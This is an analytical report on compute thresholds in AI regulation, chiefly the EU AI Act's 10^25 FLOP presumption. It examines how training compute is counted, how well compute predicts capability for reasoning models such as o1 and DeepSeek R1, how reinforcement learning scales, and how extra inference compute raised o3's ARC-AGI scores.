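|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers | No |
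| Evaluations, and experiments whose only product is knowledge | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100. They exclude the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public data.

These rules can put the same model on either side of the line. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses the model to generate 5 trillion tokens of text. Generation takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer keeps the best tenth of the text and trains the model on it, adding another 3 × 10^23. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, just above the line. If the developer had found the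 same tenth on a public website, the total would be 9.3 × 10^24 and the law's presumption would not apply, although the finished model would be identical.

The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in a provider's estimate. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so using cheaper, less precise arithmetic does not lower a developer's total.

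Small errors in the count matter more because regulators can't check it. Cloud companies could in principle confirm the totals, but nobody has set up a way for them to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found no independent technical mechanism for verifying the reported figures.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They considered it unclear whether the Act authorises the Commission to obtain cloud companies' data. One check they suggest is to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. But such a model might just as easily come from an honest developer with better methods, so the check is only as reliable as compute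 is at predicting capability.

### The lower line at 10^23

The 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it didn't consider representative.

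The figure of 10^23 is meant to correspond to a model with about a billion parameters, a size that the Act's recitals mention, but the correspondence is loose. Of the eight models in the guidelines' annex, the one with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model with a billion parameters would need only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 800 times less than the line. The Commission's figure therefore depends on developers' current habit of training small models on very large amounts of data.

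The Commission treats the lower line as an indication, which other evidence can override. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the line can qualify if it is versatile enough. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the JRC, describes a more direct approach that measures a model's abilities in four areas, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combines the scores into a single measure of generality. The Commission has said that it may take benchmarks into account in the future, but for now it prefers a number that small companies can easily calculate.

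### How many models are above the line

GPT-4 was the first model known to have crossed 10^25, in March 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models, using published details where it could and estimates where developers disclosed little. It counted about two new ones a month during 2024. At that rate, the total would be around 65 in December 2026. The true figure is probably higher, since Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to cross the line within months.

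*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast, made in early 2025. It projects the total compute available for training and divides it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, which it assumes will largely continue. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

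As compute gets cheaper, more models cross the line. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million, under optimistic assumptions and excluding staff and earlier experiments. They also cited evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Training runs of this size, which only a few very rich companies could afford in 2023, are therefore becoming affordable for many smaller ones.

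The Commission has few people to deal with models above the line. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. With 65 such models, that would be nearly two per staff member.

Erben and colleagues think compute is best suited to finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend reviewing the line twice a year and raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. If Kumar and Manning are right, even the higher line would cover too many models by 2028. The number of models covered would be steadier if the line moved with the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of that run's compute, and Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule of this kind would cover 14 to 16 new models a year.

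A line that moves with the largest training run also has a drawback. If the largest run grew from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the line would rise from 10^25 to 10^26, and a new model of 5 × 10^25 would escape duties that applied to an equally capable model a year earlier. That makes sense if the aim is to study the most advanced models as they appear, but less sense if the aim is to control a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, which doesn't shrink when a competitor builds something larger. To control such a danger, the line should fall over time, since better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities points towards the first aim, while its duty to reduce risks suggests the second.

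### Capability on either side of the line

Nothing in the scaling law makes 10^25 FLOP special. With the 2022 constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has only about 3% less avoidable loss than one trained with 0.9 × 10^25. Any threshold on a smooth curve separates cases that are nearly the same, as a speed limit does, and that is no reason to avoid thresholds. The threshold would have a more serious problem if models well above it were no more capable than models below it.

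Few developers publish their training compute, so the cleanest comparison is from 2024, when Meta released three openly available models trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text each. By the 6ND formula, both 70-billion-parameter models fall below the line, and the 405-billion-parameter model used about six times as much compute. The scores come from Meta's model card for Llama 3.3.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
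|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.0% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 48.0% | 50.5% | 49.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 77.0% | 73.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5% | 88.4% | 89.0% |

Llama 3.1 70B and 405B were released together, and the larger model did better on every test, as a defender of the threshold would expect. Five months later, Llama 3.3 70B had caught up with the 405B model in programming and passed it in mathematics. It also led in science, but that lead means little because the test has only about 200 questions. Meta credited the gains to better post-training and listed the same number of chip-hours for both 70B models. Compared with Llama 3.1 70B, six times the compute raised the mathematics score by 6 points, while better post-training raised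 it by 9. The 405B model kept its whole lead in general knowledge.

Three models from one company can't establish how well the line works in general. But they fit what Erben and colleagues found in the wider research: compute predicts average performance across many tasks only weakly, and does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

### The dispute over compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler defend the line as much for its practicality as for its predictive value. Regulators need a way to choose which models to examine, early enough to require precautions during training. Benchmark scores aren't available until there is a model to test, and user numbers aren't available until after its release. A developer can also deliberately make a model score badly on a benchmark, whereas using less compute with the same methods actually makes the model weaker. Heim and Koessler point out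 that other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, though this doesn't imply that smaller platforms are safe.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) make much the same case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lennart Heim co-wrote that paper, the JRC study and the paper with Koessler.

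Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better data, fine-tuning and step-by-step prompting can make a model more capable with little extra training compute, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, did better than Falcon 180B, which had more than 20 times as many parameters and had come out only seven months earlier.

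The example is weaker when measured in compute. Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth as many parameters as Falcon, but it was trained on far more text, so by the 6ND formula it used about a fifth as much compute. Both models were also far below 10^25. Still, a fivefold compute disadvantage overcome in seven months is hard to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's expectation that the link between compute and risk will weaken only gradually.

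Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribed the laws that use them. They have a point about the EU, where crossing the line leads to tests and risk assessments rather than a ban. But they also cite Hooker when they call compute a very crude proxy for risk, so the two sides are closer than the tone suggests. Hooker recommended keeping compute thresholds, but adjusting them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

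The remaining dispute is mostly about how much harm the filter's mistakes do. If a harmless model is above the line, its provider pays for some unnecessary tests and can ask for an exemption. The only remedy for a dangerous model below the line is for the Commission to notice and designate it. Heim and Koessler's arguments deal well with the first kind of mistake, but Hooker's examples are mainly of the second. The line is defensible as long as the Commission looks for capable models beneath it, but a unit of 36 people that already has dozens of models above the line will struggle to do so.

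### Using the filter to measure change

Most of the reasons for using compute as a filter, such as ease of calculation and early availability, are irrelevant to measuring how much capability has changed. The only relevant one is that compute correlates with capability, and Erben and colleagues explicitly advise against using that correlation to track particular levels of capability over time, because better methods keep changing it. Heim and Koessler suggest retesting improved versions of a model periodically, and whenever a version amounts to a new model family. They don't recommend a factor of compute growth that should trigger retesting.

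The EU takes a similar approach to a provider's own updates. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they require the provider to assess risks continuously throughout. They set no factor by which compute must grow before a new assessment is due.

The Commission's guidelines use compute to measure change when a different company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. It says it uses a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. But it offers no evidence that significant change begins at a third, and it acknowledges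 that few modifications currently reach that level.

There is evidence that large changes can happen well below the one-third threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, spent about 20% of its compute budget on post-training. That is a quarter of the remaining 80%, so an outside company that made the same improvement would not become the provider of a new model. Llama 3.3 improved at mathematics with no recorded increase in compute.

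The rule can also give two companies different duties for the same work. If the original model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for a modification is a third of that, about 1.7 × 10^25. But a company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has to use a third of 10^25 instead, or 3.3 × 10^24. A company that modifies the model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore becomes a provider only if it has to use the lower threshold.

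*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), another study for the JRC, examines how to measure such changes. One of its two approaches directly compares the original and modified models' abilities, or their answers to individual questions. The other relies on proxies such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. The direct approach would detect an improvement like Llama 3.3's, but it requires testing both versions, and a compute rule exists largely to spare companies and regulators that work.

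## Reasoning models since 2024: capability gains without larger pretraining runs

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full o1 three months later. o1 scored 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, while GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from, scored 50%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, so comparing the two models is a good way to test whether a compute trigger can detect a large gain in capability.

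### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training starts from a pretrained model and rewards it for getting answers right. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as an equation with a numerical solution or a program that has to pass certain tests.
2. The model writes several complete solutions, often thousands of tokens long. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
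3. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The developer repeats this thousands of times with new problems. Nobody has to write out worked solutions or mark individual steps. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working become more common because solutions that include them more often reach the right answer.

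In a common version of the method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model R1-Zero, the software weights each solution by comparing it with the others for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score from the solution's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

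Reasoning training depends on problems that the model can already solve occasionally. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 0.8%. The model has to get this initial ability from pretraining, which is one reason pretraining is still needed.

R1-Zero shows the effect with few complications, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. According to Epoch AI, its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American math competition problems, rose from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. R1-Zero's solutions also grew much longer during training, so it was using more inference compute by the end.

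### From GPT-4o to o1

Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, o1 at its longest thinking setting. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on Level 5 of the MATH benchmark, where o1-high made about a tenth as many mistakes. Epoch AI argued that if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining, the scores would barely have changed. The scaling law supports this, since with the 2022 constants, 10% more compute removes only about 1.4% of a model's avoidable loss.

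This comparison relies on two guesses, because OpenAI had not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o or published the compute for either model. Epoch AI's best estimate is less than 10%, but elsewhere it used a looser limit of 20%.

Better evidence about the base model appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply that compared loss with scores on a capability index called AECI. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site.

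| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which is expected if both came from the same pretrained model. Two separate pretraining runs could have reached the same loss by coincidence, but Epoch AI's guess that the two models share a pretrained model now looks much more likely to be right. The amount of compute OpenAI added is still uncertain.

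The table also shows that the relationship between loss and capability failed, while the one between compute and loss held. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Compute and loss both changed little between GPT-4o and o1, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gain of the same kind, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

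### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing o1 with the company triggers requires expressing its improvement as a multiple of pretraining compute, known as the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposed this measure and applied it to techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

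Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same idea to o1. The method has three steps:

1. Take a family of models without reasoning training, such as the earlier GPT models, and fit an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute.
2. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide that amount by the compute of the model the reasoning model was probably built from.

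On GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, Epoch AI found gains between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Even the central estimate is doubtful. The pairs are partly guesswork, and the high estimates describe pretraining runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text. The estimates are also biased downwards, because later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute. The fitted curve includes some of the benefit of those methods in the effect of compute, so it underestimates the compute needed to match o1's score.

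Kaplan's figures allow a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Assuming GPT-4o used about as much as GPT-4, a tenfold increase added 10 points on the index. The 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 would then correspond to a factor of 10^1.55, or about 35, which is well above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range.

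Some of the gain comes from better training and some from longer thinking. Epoch AI separated the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and found that they contributed about equally. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2 (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). The separation isn't clean, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking increased its output another 10 to 20 times.

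The gain also varies by subject. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock version of AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. A creative writing benchmark and a test of identifying where a photograph was taken were among those that barely improved. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview brought little improvement in personal writing and editing. But reasoning training may also help on tasks where a computer can't check the answer, since o1 beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers.

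### The o1 step under each trigger

Only OpenAI's twofold rule applied to o1, but testing the same step against Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules shows how much the result depends on the method of measurement.

| Measure of the step from GPT-4o to o1 | Factor | 2x rule (OpenAI) | 4x rule (Anthropic) | 6x rule (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | about 1.1 | No test | No test | No test |
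| Effective compute, from pretraining loss | about 1.0 | No test | No test | No test |
| Compute-equivalent gain on GPQA Diamond | about 9 | Test | Test | Test |
| The same, with half the gain credited to longer thinking | about 3 | Test | No test | No test |

Effective compute calculated from pretraining loss, the example Anthropic gave in 2023, would have reflected this capability step no better than the raw compute count. The compute-equivalent gain does reflect the step on a science test, but not on a creative writing test.

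The other parts of these policies would have worked better. OpenAI's framework also called for tests after a "major algorithmic breakthrough", which describes o1 well, and OpenAI tested the model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. A three-month timer started at GPT-4o's release in May 2024 would have run out before o1-preview, and a six-month timer between o1-preview and the full o1.

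The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably covers o1, but it does not cover DeepSeek's R1, which had comparable benchmark results. If GPT-4o was already above the threshold, as is likely, the same duties would cover both it and o1. *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, The Decoder's report on an analysis by Epoch AI, puts R1's reasoning training at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If that was a fifth of pretraining compute, as with R1-Zero, the total was about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold.

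### A stronger model with less training compute

With o1, capability rose a lot for a small increase in training compute. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model without reasoning training. GPT-5, released that August, was stronger on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI considered it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact totals are uncertain (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

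Capability gains without larger pretraining runs broke a long pattern in which each whole-numbered generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining on that trend.

Epoch AI explains the reversal with a simplified budget in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance, an equally good model would need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million. This assumes that a gain measured on a few benchmarks holds for the model as a whole, and Epoch AI presents the tenfold saving only as a rough estimate.

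Giving GPT-4.5 the new post-training might have produced a better model still, and the budget doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't do it. Epoch AI attributes the decision mostly to time. Reasoning training needs many experiments, which run more slowly on a larger model, and a supply of good problems, which takes time to build. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and regarded this as "a big disaster". Lower running costs may also have favored a smaller model, but Epoch AI wasn't sure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

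GPT-4.5 was as good as its compute implied, although its reception led to claims that pretraining had stopped working. tmychow fitted a trend to Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of each other and so differed mainly in compute. The trend predicted how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat that prediction. OpenAI's loss figures also show an improvement, with GPT-4.5's loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. By then, however, OpenAI had already found a cheaper way to get a better model.

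GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a rule that calls for a test when compute grows by a set amount would not have applied, however small that amount. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch AI index, and GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the index in Kaplan's article. The two scales seem close, differing by 0.2 points for o1 and 2 points for o3, so the gap between the models is about 13 points, or almost a year of progress at the recent average rate.

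OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final training run used less.

### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that labs had been able to scale up reasoning training within their existing budgets only because it started so small. Once reasoning training took up much of the budget, further growth would require a larger one. Epoch also expected OpenAI to have many more chips soon.

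At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's Aidan Clark described it as the company's largest training run (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (quoted in PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*).

OpenAI gave the number of chips but not the total compute in FLOP. Suppose each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, about 40% of the rated 16-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the run lasted three months. The total would then be 100,000 × 10^15 × 7.9 × 10^6 seconds, or about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The length of the run is a guess, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but it is close to the 10^27 FLOP expected for GPT-5 from the old trend.

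It is hard to tell how much this improved capability. Clark said that, on the tests OpenAI monitors during pretraining, Astra improved on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by more than Sol had improved on its predecessor. However, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only 4 points more than Sol. That is about three and a half months of progress at the average rate. The gain may be small partly because many benchmarks had little room left for improvement. Franzen reports scores of 96% on GPQA Diamond and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Still, it is odd that the company's largest training run added 4 points to one index when a small amount of reasoning training in 2024 had added about 15 to a similar one.

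Pretraining has clearly recovered. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o equals about 15 months of progress at the old rate and about two months at the new one. More compute, better methods and more suitable data could all have contributed, and the loss figures alone can't separate their effects. The figures also measure loss only on OpenAI's own code, so if newer models train on more code, their loss on this test will fall faster than their loss on text in general.

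### One jump or a lasting change

The index shows a sustained increase in the rate of progress, not a single jump at o1 followed by a return to the old rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% from October 2024.

The faster rate has continued. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year.

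It is less certain that reasoning training caused the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* says the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but its estimated date is five months before o1-preview came out. The date may be imprecise, or other improvements in post-training may have already begun to speed up progress. Better evidence for reasoning training is that models without it gained only about 6 points a year on the Epoch AI index. But this comparison is biased, because once reasoning training worked, developers had little reason to put their best efforts into models without it.

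By 2026 the capability gains were even harder to explain, because pretraining loss was also falling much faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

### How far reinforcement learning scales

OpenAI's o3 came four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute for reasoning training. In 2025, leading companies were increasing their compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. The amounts were still small. The Decoder reports that reasoning training typically took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, compared with more than 10^26 for all of xAI's Grok 3. At tenfold every four months, a company at 10^24 would reach 10^26 in eight months. Josh You of Epoch AI expected growth to slow after that to about fourfold a year, because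 the supply of chips would then limit reasoning training as it does other training.

Two lines of research from 2025 deal with what the extra compute buys. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that the results follow an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is its score at the start, and A is the ceiling that it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, increasing compute from C_mid to ten times C_mid takes the model from 50% to 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase takes it only to 99%. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling,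 while others only let the model approach it with less compute.

Pretraining loss also flattens out, but over many more powers of ten of compute. With reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in compute can improve performance a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where on the curve the run starts. The developer can get past the ceiling by changing the problems, the method or the base model, but the compute count doesn't capture changes to the problems or the method. The experiments are also a limited guide to leading models. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, the same order of magnitude as the 140,000 GPU-hours (about 10^23 FLOP) that Nvidia used for the reasoning training of one of its Llama-Nemotron models.

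In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect poor returns from reasoning training. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, each token carries about 2.8 bits that the model had failed to predict. In reasoning training, the model writes a whole solution and then learns only whether it was right, which is at most one bit. If the solution is 10,000 tokens long, that is 28,000 times less information per token. Ord estimates that this ratio generally ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

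Taken alone, this argument understates what reinforcement learning can do, because R1-Zero gained 61 percentage points from reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining. A bit that tells the model whether it solved the problem evidently improves it far more than a bit about the next word on a web page. The argument is stronger as a forecast, because companies want models that can do longer tasks, and a task that takes a million tokens gives a hundredth as many right-or-wrong verdicts for the same compute as one that takes 10,000.

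Ord also estimated from the charts OpenAI published with o1 that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised AIME scores about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute did. By that estimate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. He concluded that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from teaching models to use longer thinking. Epoch AI's roughly even split for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less extreme, but both estimates are uncertain because they are based on so few models.

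There is little public evidence on how large reinforcement learning's share of training compute had become by 2026. Reinforcement learning compute can't have kept growing at its 2025 rate. Tenfold growth every four months from 10^24 FLOP in April 2025 would have passed 10^28 by the end of 2026, more than ten times the rough estimate for all of Astra's training. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. That limits the amount of reinforcement learning compute in those models but not its share, which could be a tenth of a model's total or more than half.

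### Whether total compute becomes a better guide again

Total training compute would better reflect growth in reinforcement learning if reinforcement learning already made up a large share of it. If reinforcement learning starts at a share s of the total and its compute grows tenfold while pretraining stays the same, the total grows by a factor of 1 + 9s. With a starting share of 1%, that factor is only 1.09. The total doubles with a starting share of about 11%, quadruples with 33%, and grows sixfold with 56%.

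The increase in training compute from o1 to o3 falls short of all of these. If o1's reasoning training took a tenth as much compute as pretraining, the highest value in Epoch AI's estimate, then tenfold growth in reasoning training raised the total from 1.1 to 2.0 times the pretraining compute, a factor of 1.8. If it took a hundredth as much, the factor was 1.09. Capability rose by 6.5 points on Kaplan's index. In a later model that divides its compute evenly between pretraining and reasoning training, the same tenfold growth in reasoning training would multiply the total by 5.5 and require a new test under both the twofold and the fourfold rules.

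As post-training's share of compute grows, the value of a FLOP could also become more similar in post-training and pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute in late 2024 was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, although post-training used only about a hundredth as much, so a FLOP of post-training was worth about a hundred FLOP of pretraining at the margin. If tripling either one still brings the same benefit when both are the same size, a FLOP is worth the same in each and adding them together makes sense. But the S-shaped curve suggests that the benefit of tripling changes, and a company with a new method or a better set of problems could start a new curve at any time.

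OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much this matters. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, and proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, of Anthropic, welcomes the data but objects to relying on loss. According to oaoage, he argues that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, that it changes with the training setup and the format of the test, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

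Pachocki is right that reasoning training needs a strong base model, and among the models without reasoning training, GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, as he would expect. But o3 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. Loss and pretraining compute are useful for comparing models with similar post-training. They failed in 2024 because one company had a new kind of post-training that the others didn't have yet.

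Kaplan's point about incentives also applies, less strongly, to total training compute. A company can't lower its total by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but it can get a more capable model for the same total whenever reinforcement learning adds more capability per unit of compute than pretraining does. It can also improve results without more training compute by letting the model reason for longer, which accounted for about half of the gain that Epoch AI measured in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

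## Compute spent when a model is run: o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. This is the best-known demonstration of what extra inference compute can do. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-4o scored 5%.

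### One model at two settings

At OpenAI's direction, the foundation ran o3 at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results below for 100 unpublished puzzles.

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
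| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The higher setting used about 172 times as much compute. Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both columns, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. This cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5. The foundation has recalculated o3's costs twice using the prices of other OpenAI models, so the ratio between the settings is more reliable than either dollar figure.

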